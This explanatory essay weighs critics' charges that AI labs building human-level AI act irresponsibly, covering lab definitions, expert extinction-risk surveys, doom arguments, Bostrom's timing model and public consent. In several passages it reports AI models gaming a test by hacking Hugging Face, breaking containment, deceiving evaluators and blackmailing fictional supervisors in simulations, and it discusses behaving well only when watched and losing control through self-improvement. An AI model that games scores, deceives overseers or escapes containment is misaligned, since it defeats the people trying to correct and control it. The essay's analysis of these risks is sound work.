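# The charge that building human-level AI is irresponsible: what critics say and how the labs answer

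## What the labs are building, and what "irresponsible" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The idea is older than the companies now trying to build it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security, and notes that several AI companies now say they intend to build AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

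Many scientists, former employees, politicians and members of the public call this project irresponsible, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word, so a reply to one complaint may not answer another. The labs also differ in how they define AGI.

### The goal in the labs' own words

The most quoted definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A model that passed every university exam but needed close human supervision would not qualify. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's aims, keeps AGI in the mission but does not define it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the new text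 as a shift in focus from AGI to who holds power.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's definition instead requires AI to outperform humans at paid work. In the accompanying technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a more capable system than the DeepMind definition requires, one that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This higher threshold comes from a graded scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Nearly a year later, other DeepMind researchers, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), admitted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the field had no clear framework for measuring progress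 and that the ambiguity could hinder responsible governance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, says that he dislikes "AGI" and describes "powerful AI" instead, a definition he repeated in January 2026. By this he means a model that

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields;
- can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do;
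- carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to;
- has no body, but can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer;
- runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The last item on the list, scale, matters as much as Nobel-level ability. One machine with the abilities of a competent engineer would be a useful colleague, but no employer or government has ever dealt with a million of them working at ten times human speed. Shah and colleagues make the same point about automating abilities no better than a human's at scale.

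Meta aims to go beyond human-level AI. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg promises "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within the next few years, as a personal agent for everyone.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether a rival has reached that point depends on which of the definitions above applies.

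### Superintelligence, alignment and self-improvement

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level, so they treat stronger systems as a serious possibility. Yet they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They justify this by assuming that abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort, which would let a lab test its methods at each step and fix them before the next. They concede that a single leap from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete would very likely bring some major problem nobody had foreseen.

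Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Dragan and colleagues give an example of failure in which someone asks an AI system to book cinema seats, and it hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. This fits the wording of the request but isn't what the person wanted. The customer would soon find out, but supervision is harder when the supervisor cannot judge the work. As an example of such work, Dragan and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo whose strength even experts failed to see at the time. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and supervisor widens, and they plan to use AI systems to help check other AI systems.

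Zuckerberg uses "alignment" differently, to mean that an agent shares its user's goals and not the company's. He rejects the idea that any one system could suit everybody's values, and adds that once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, alignment to individuals will have been solved. That inference is weak, because mass adoption would be evidence that people find the agents useful and trust them, but it would not rule out a failure that worries safety researchers, in which a system behaves well under observation and differently elsewhere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that dangerous behaviour could arise in training and stay hidden during tests and small-scale use.

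Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the work of building more capable successors. Automated research yields better and more numerous AI systems, which do more research, in a repeating loop. The worry is that people would have only a few weeks or months to notice a mistake before the next generation inherited it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Zuckerberg thinks any lab that refuses to give the loop substantial computing power will fall behind. Not everyone believes the loop is close, as the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* shows.

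### How near the goal looks

The charge of recklessness is harder to dismiss in late 2026 than it was ten years ago, when one could say the labs had no chance of succeeding. In June Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that powerful AI was likely if the trend held for another year or two. He sells the product, so his forecast deserves some discount, but the year's incidents do not depend on his word. In September Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, was describing frontier models that had violated their instructions in testing and in some cases broken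 containment and hacked real companies. It also described models that tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors in controlled simulations. None of this proves that AGI is near. *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, a score of 57% and found it badly lacking in long-term memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on the same scale, and the labs have released stronger models since GPT-5.

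### Five accusations in one word

The claim that the risk is too great rests on three premises: a system much more capable than people could do irreversible harm, nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and the expected benefits do not justify the gamble. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, made the first two points to TVW. He also said the median AI researcher surveyed by the group AI Impacts saw something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" if development continues. Amodei disputes that catastrophe is inevitable or even probable from first principles, but he calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability. He and Scher disagree about how likely catastrophe is and whether those odds justify continuing development.

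Another charge is that nobody authorised the labs to build human-level AI. Someone can hold this view and still think the danger is small. The principle is that a company needs some form of agreement from the people it exposes to a hazard, or whose working lives it remakes, even if it is right about the hazard. Labs accept much of this principle. Altman wants democratic processes, and not just AI labs, to settle the key decisions about AI. He should therefore explain which process approved the decisions OpenAI has already made.

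*The goal is badly chosen.* A critic may want AI for finding drugs or forecasting floods and still see no reason to build a general replacement for human workers. This objection applies to OpenAI's definition, since a system that outperforms people at most paid work is by definition a substitute for them. Zuckerberg, who runs a lab himself, makes a version of this objection. He writes that he cannot understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build that future, and he accuses other labs of aiming at automation when they should aim at invention. An agent "beyond human capacity" may not avoid the same complaint.

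*The motives are corrupted.* Critics who make this charge say that money, power or rivalry drives the work and that talk of benefiting humanity is cover. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* makes the charge against Meta, describing a future that is "primarily good for Meta". A bad motive makes a lab's claims about its machine less credible, though it doesn't make the machine dangerous. That loss of credibility matters because the labs supply much of the evidence in this field. OpenAI recognized part of the problem early, expressing concern in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

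*The promised care is not taken.* Critics who make this charge say the labs have broken their word. The labs have published commitments, notably safety frameworks that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, so critics can compare what the labs do with what they promised. Of the five charges, this is the only one a lab could refute completely by behaving well.

Critics who make these charges may object to the goal, the pace or the conduct, depending on what a lab would have to change before they withdrew the charge. Those who object to the goal would accept only abandoning the project. Those who object to the pace would accept the same project spread over more years, and those who object to the conduct would be satisfied by better testing, honest reporting or outside inspection. The risk claim can be an objection to the goal or to the pace, depending on whether the critic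 thinks more time would solve alignment. Labs tend to concede more on pace and conduct than on the goal. According to Scientific American, Anthropic wants every lab, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. Amodei has asked for mandatory outside testing modeled on aviation, with government power to block a release, but neither proposal would have labs abandon powerful AI.

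### Two invented labs

Suppose a lab called Lantern sets out to build superintelligence. An endowment funds it, so it has no investors to please. It publishes every test result, keeps every promise, and would halt if a system failed a test. But none of its tests can show how a system far smarter than its staff will behave once they can no longer check the system's work.

A second company, Thimble, makes an app that identifies birds by their song. Thimble promised to delete its users' recordings but keeps them. It advertises an accuracy figure it never measured, and it released the app early to beat a competitor.

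| Accusation | Lantern | Thimble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is too great | Holds | Fails |
| Nobody authorised it | Holds, unless the public agreed | Fails for the project, though users never agreed to the storage |
| The goal is badly chosen | Holds | Fails |
| The motives are corrupted | Fails | Holds |
| The promised care is not taken | Fails | Holds |

Both companies are irresponsible, but they have almost nothing else in common. Thimble needs a regulator and perhaps a fine. Lantern would come top of any ranking of corporate safety practices, but it could not satisfy the people who think it should not be doing this at all by improving those practices further.

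Ordinary speech counts the choice of a project as part of being careful, so one could object that Lantern, a careful lab with a reckless goal, is a contradiction. But when labs defend their care, they mostly describe how they carry out the project (tests, monitoring, staged release). Lantern shows that this kind of defence doesn't establish whether the goal itself is responsible.

The case can also test whether critics object to the pace of development. If Lantern took forty years instead of four, while researchers worked out how to supervise systems cleverer than themselves, some critics would relent and others would not.

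The accusations are logically separate, but in practice they reinforce each other. A broken promise at Thimble violates some birdwatchers' privacy. At Lantern, promises are the main protection anyone has, so breaking even one would also be evidence about the risk. The real labs differ from both, but critics accuse them of some of each one's faults.

### Who the critics are

AI safety researchers such as Scher press the risk claim hardest, and MIRI objects to building superintelligence with anything like current methods. AI ethics scholars study harms that already exist, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Many of them distrust both the labs and the people who warn of extinction. TVW reports that some sceptics say talk of doomsday distracts from immediate effects and could produce rules that favour the technology giants over smaller competitors.

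Open-source advocates, who want AI models that anyone can inspect and modify, fear concentrated control of AI more than a takeover by AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown and calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Safety researchers who want to restrict access to the strongest models are asking for something close to what LeCun fears.

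Former staff have inside knowledge and tend to talk about the labs' conduct and pace. A resignation from Anthropic helped prompt Huo's report, in which researchers worried that the industry was racing ahead while safety measures lagged. Members of the public have also protested the pace, marching through San Francisco in July 2026 under the name "Stop the AI Race".

Politicians are on both sides. Donald Trump has stressed beating China, signed executive orders to limit state regulation, and chosen a voluntary arrangement under which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. Some critics doubt the labs can build what they promise at all, and Fortune (2026) reported that some derided Zuckerberg's essay as fantastical. If they are right, the claim about risk becomes much less urgent, but the complaints about motive and broken promises still apply.

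The labs criticise their critics and one another. Amodei complains of "doomerism", by which he means a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk that demands extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In the same essay he calls it absurd to dismiss the danger, as he thinks many American policymakers do. Zuckerberg finds it surprising that so many of the people developing AI talk so much about doom. For him, the "most dangerous scenario" is one in which labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even in the name of safety.

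## Whether the risk is too great to take

The charge that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives comes down to a short argument.

1. Building superintelligence carries a real chance of killing everyone, or of permanently taking control of the future away from people.
2. Nobody may impose a chance like that on others without a very strong justification.
3. The labs have no such justification.

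Anyone who accepts all three premises should want the labs to stop. Most lab heads have publicly accepted something close to the first premise, so they and the critics disagree mainly about the third. Sceptics such as LeCun reject the first premise.

### What the lab heads signed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. The signatories want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The names on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, then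 OpenAI's chief scientist, and xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Meta's leaders had not signed when the Center published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence gives no probability, and people read it differently. Two days later, the security researcher Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it without believing AI could drive humanity extinct. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought AI was likewise "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and who wanted more weight given to harms already under way. He ended by telling himself not to sign group statements.

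So a signature shows that someone wants serious precautions, but it is little guide to the odds they would give of catastrophe. The lab heads' own remarks are better evidence, and Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* quotes many of them. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Amodei said in 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, which is a claim about possibility rather than a forecast. Still, a lab whose chief executive has talked this way can't credibly dismiss the first premise as science fiction.

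### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the autumn 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. The main question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Some respondents, chosen at random, got one of two variants instead.

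| What the question asked about (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate was twice as high when the question specified loss of control. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers evidently depend on what the wording brings to mind. Grace and colleagues cite a related study with a far larger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers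 asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader defends the method by pointing out that four wordings of the question gave similar results. That is a fair answer to the complaint that one loaded phrase produced the headline number, but it doesn't address the worry about example odds.

The group asked the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the main question had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the findings. Across the three variants combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Scher's figure of 10% matches the median, but his phrase "kills us all" leaves out half of the question. A respondent who expected people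 to survive but permanently lose control would also have given a high number.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied in 2023, and 10% in 2024. If worried people are more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, the medians are too high. A Scientific American article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, argues that the survey overstates the danger. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for such a bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That helps, but the check could compare only known characteristics, and nobody knows what the 85% who didn't reply think. The staff of frontier labs are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to.

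An extreme case shows how much self-selection can affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the event started, their median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was around 50%. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have pushed the answers up.

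Expertise in AI doesn't settle much either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may reveal a real danger, or people who already worry may be the ones who study them. In the December 2024 round, a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field "can't agree on anything".

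He's right that there is no consensus number. But the first premise requires only a real chance, and 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million. Rejecting the premise based on these surveys would mean siding with the least worried quarter of researchers and then choosing an estimate well below even their upper figure.

### One in ten, from people close to the work

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable to me" (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*). The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*,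 2026). Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*), but many headlines left this out.

Others give higher numbers or none. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss. Both spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, whose organisers admit that they recruited through their own contacts, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher quoted in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, gave no number. He spoke of "meaningful risk", but placed an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

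A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year from all causes, so if Hinton's figure is right, AI will be a greater threat to the average person's life over the coming decade than everything else combined.

Nobody calculated the figure from past cases, because there are none. Hinton was agreeing that a number sounded reasonable, and people often say ten percent when they think something is unlikely but too likely to dismiss. The estimates do show that people who build these systems share the worry, even though their careers would be easier without it.

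Another 10% figure gets confused with these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continued as usual, and that five still did if governments and companies took practical countermeasures. But "catastrophic" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so the results are weak evidence about extinction.

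### The case for near-certain doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think 10% is far too low. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue roughly as follows. Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals, and they can't tell what those goals are by inspecting the numbers. A system made this way may do well in training and still have goals nobody intended. If it is much more capable than people, it could kill them without hating them, by using the land, energy and materials they live on. Developers couldn't learn from the first failure, because nobody would be left to try again.

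Truthdig quotes a comparison Sutskever once used to describe the third step. People like animals, he said, but they don't ask the animals for permission when they want a highway between two cities.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sums up their view of superintelligence as "almost certain doom", though he adds that they seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

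The argument is weakest in moving from "nobody can check the goals" to "the goals will almost certainly be lethal". Not knowing a system's goals would ordinarily be a reason for wide uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so even goals close to the intended ones would be lethal. But training favours systems that behave in ways people approve of, so it doesn't pick goals at random. Nobody knows how far that behaviour would carry over to a much more powerful system.

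This year's evidence partly supports them. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly to find out how a test was scoring them and to beat it, according to the investigation that SMARTmania summarises. OpenAI wanted agents that could do the task, but these pursued the score instead, which is the kind of mismatch the book describes. However, people noticed and contained the attack, which the book says won't be possible with superintelligence.

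The "no second try" step is also weaker if abilities grow smoothly, as Shah and colleagues assume, than if recursive self-improvement makes them leap. Nobody has yet shown such a leap. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at making further changes, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that this doesn't amount to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

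### LeCun's objection

LeCun disputes an earlier step in the argument. He has long held that intelligence and the desire for power are separate. He argues that evolution made humans want to dominate, and that a machine will have only the drives its builders give it. AI researchers lean toward his view. When Grace and colleagues asked them about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not.

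This is an incomplete reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, however. The highway builders in Sutskever's comparison disregard animals without wishing to dominate them. LeCun's argument also requires that engineers be able to give a very capable machine goals and limits that hold. He thinks they can, by designing systems differently from today's chatbots. He may be right, but he is predicting that somebody will solve the alignment problem, and a critic can reasonably ask to see the solution first.

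LeCun's other reason is that he sees control over information as a more pressing danger. Whoever controls AI, he told TVW, "will mediate all of our information diet". Surveyed researchers also put this kind of harm higher. In the December 2024 round, 83% saw AI-assisted false information as a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, Portfolio reports. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Someone can agree with LeCun about all of this and still put the chance of extinction at 5%, since a more likely danger doesn't remove a less likely one.

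### Imposing a risk on other people

The second premise is ethical, and the labs hardly dispute it. People accept small risks imposed by others, such as aircraft flying over their houses. They accept much less risk when the harm would be total and permanent. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1% chance means 8 million.

The Truthdig article has a version that avoids the argument over odds. Its author imagines a neighbour, Tom, who does chemistry in his flat. Tom says that his next experiment might help to cure cancer, or might blow up the whole apartment complex. He may be lying or deluded, but the author calls the police anyway. Likewise, the author says, a person who believes their work could kill everyone shouldn't be doing it, whether or not they're right. (The author doubts that AGI will kill everyone and cares more about present harms such as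 the exploitation of workers.)

Tom's neighbours can object to his willingness to gamble with their lives, even if his chemicals turn out to be harmless. But the example doesn't fully support the critics' case. The police in the story investigate before they confiscate anything, and Tom offers only "some part" in a cure. The labs say the actual situation matches a different version of the story, in which Tom credibly offers to save every cancer patient in the city and the neighbours are dying of cancer themselves. Some of those neighbours would want to know the odds before calling the police.

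### The reply that waiting kills people too

Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that faster science and higher productivity would bring enormous gains in quality of life. If they are right, some of the people who die during each year of delay would have lived had the technology come sooner.

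Bostrom has worked this argument out in detail. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die on the table but will certainly die without the surgery. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He then supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Call the chance that it kills everyone at launch *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

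(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Nearly all of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. That is still far above the risk most researchers fear, so even quite modest assumptions favour launching now over never launching.

Hardly anyone faces that choice, though, and Bostrom also asks how long to wait before launching. In his model, safety research lowers the risk during the wait, but people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years and often close to zero. It is longest when safety research advances slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and achieves little if progress is very slow. If the risk is extremely high and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to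 launch. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the position abhorrent. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that the AI race might kill him before he reaches 65.

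Three things weaken Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a defence of the labs. He counts only people who are alive now. The version he posted online opens with a caution that he has left out the reduction of existential risk for its own sake. A reply in another discussion of the paper, apparently his, adds that he would not endorse this stance all things considered.

The risk and the benefit also tend to come together. A reader commenting on Hanania's article observed that in many of the futures where AI doesn't kill us, it never becomes superhuman and doesn't cure everything either. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance that superintelligence is ever built at 50%. If all the danger comes from superintelligence, then building it carries a 20% risk of extinction, which is the figure to weigh against the cures.

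It also matters who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an analysis posted on a forum for effective altruists, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors would accept larger ones. An ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries may sincerely think the risk is worth taking and still be the wrong person to make that decision.

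### What a year of delay has to buy

A simpler sum makes the disagreement easier to see. About 60 million people die each year out of a population of 8 billion. Assume that superintelligence, once it works, would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. On the other side, every percentage point by which the extra year cuts the risk of extinction saves 80 million lives in expectation. The two are equal when the cut is

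60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, gives almost the same answer, 0.78 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of lives makes little difference, because people who die waiting lose the same long future as people who would die in a catastrophe.

| Assumption | Lives a year's delay costs | Cut in extinction risk that breaks even |
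| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence prevents all deaths | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| It prevents a tenth of them | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| It prevents all of them, and 8 trillion future people also count | 60 million | about 0.00075 points |
| It prevents all of them, and delay doesn't reduce the risk | 60 million | none does |

The first row is less favourable to the labs than it looks. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would want the extra year if safety researchers could use it to remove about a thirteenth of the danger. Someone who puts it at 1% would want the year only if researchers could remove three-quarters of the danger. If the risk is below 0.75%, a year's delay would lose more lives than it could save. The same calculation limits how long anyone should wait. Even if the risk is 10% and waiting could eliminate it entirely, a delay of more than about 13 years would lose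 more lives than it saved.

The loss from a year's delay could be a tenth of that size if superintelligence brings a smaller benefit in the end, or one that people would have got anyway. If ordinary research with narrower AI tools would have found most of the same cures in the same years, only the rest count as a benefit of superintelligence. A slow rollout doesn't reduce the loss in the long run, though drug trials and factories do take time and Amodei himself lists such bottlenecks. If cures arrive in ten stages, a year's delay makes each stage a year late, and the losses add up to the same total. At a tenth, someone who fears a 10% risk needs the year to remove less than a hundredth of that risk to justify the delay, which looks achievable with a year of serious work.

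Counting future generations changes the answer most. Extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent later generations from existing, whereas a year's delay would only give those generations the benefits a year late. If 8 trillion future lives are at stake, a thousand times the present population, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in about 130,000. Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2003, when he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Many philosophers reply that people who never exist lose nothing by not existing. But giving future people even a small fraction of the weight of living people puts the result far closer to the third row than to the first.

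The last row is the case most favorable to the labs. Delay might not reduce the risk if researchers can learn to control strong systems only by building them, or if a less careful developer used the time to get ahead. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In that case, each year of waiting would lose 60 million lives without reducing the risk. It still wouldn't follow that the labs should go ahead, because it may be right to abandon a project that is too dangerous now and can't be made safer.

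AI researchers are split almost evenly on how fast AI should progress. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said they would feel most optimistic about the next five years with faster progress, 34% with slower, and 29% with the current speed. Half of the respondents also gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so many presumably accept the first premise without wanting the labs to slow down. Their views could still be consistent, since they may think the benefits are large or that extra time wouldn't help.

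A lab that wants to rely on this justification would have to estimate the risk, how many deaths its systems would eventually prevent, and how much safer another year would make them. The third estimate matters most and is the hardest to make. The appeal to lives saved is a strong reply to people who want a permanent ban and count only those now living. It is a much weaker argument against a delay of a few years, and the lab heads seem to recognize this. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed with him, so both must think that some delay is justified despite the deaths that faster progress would have prevented.

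## Whether private companies may decide for everyone

Suppose the labs are right that a catastrophe is unlikely. A critic can still object that nobody gave them permission. A builder who lets himself into your house and remodels the kitchen has wronged you even if the work is excellent, and you don't have to show that the ceiling might have come down. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. When a project puts people in serious danger, or remakes the conditions they live under, they should have a say in whether it goes ahead.
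2. Building superintelligence would do this to everyone.
3. Most people have had no such say.

If all three are true, the labs lack the authority to go ahead, whatever the odds of disaster.

Without the word "serious", the first premise would be too broad. It would require anyone opening a bakery to consult the whole street about delivery vans. The labs' own hopes support the second premise, even without the extinction estimates. If AI comes to outperform people at most paid work, as OpenAI intends, or speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, the decision to build it affects almost everyone even if all goes well.

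In The Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa ask why firms competing for capital still decide how fast to proceed if those firms believe the consequences could be civilisational. They write that each company can think of itself as responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. Voters who can remove a government still can't see what happens inside a lab.

Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, offers a reason for asking the public early. Writing for himself and not for OpenAI, he argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and that autonomous machines may end that dependence. If he is right, a public that waits to be consulted may have no bargaining power left.

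### Three kinds of permission

A project with global effects can't require each person's consent, as surgery does, because one refusal among 8 billion people would stop it. A lab might answer that people consent by using its products. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, but they are much less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter hasn't agreed to superintelligence, and people who never use its products would live with the results too.

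Democratic authorisation means voters or their representatives approve the project itself. This happens, but rarely. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a nuclear power station their country had already built. In 2015 the British House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow a fertility treatment that uses DNA from three people. In 1954 the United States Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under federal licence.

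Regulation sets conditions on an activity, usually on the assumption that it may go ahead. Most technologies face only this kind of control, and it often comes late. Nobody voted on whether to allow the car, the web or the smartphone, and Congress didn't pass its main vehicle safety law until 1966, when Americans had been driving for more than half a century.

A lab can fairly ask why it needs a public mandate to build its product when Henry Ford didn't. In a free society, companies may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, and legislators who have heard the warnings and passed no ban have arguably made a choice. The critics' best answer is that legislatures and voters tend to make exceptions, and decide on the project itself, when the harm could be very large or hard to undo, or when a technology would fundamentally change human life. Superintelligence, as the labs describe it, meets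 all three conditions. Most of the people affected can't vote in American elections, a problem neither side has solved.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that Americans want slower development and binding rules, which gives the labs little basis for treating public silence as consent. Support for a ban depends heavily on the question asked.

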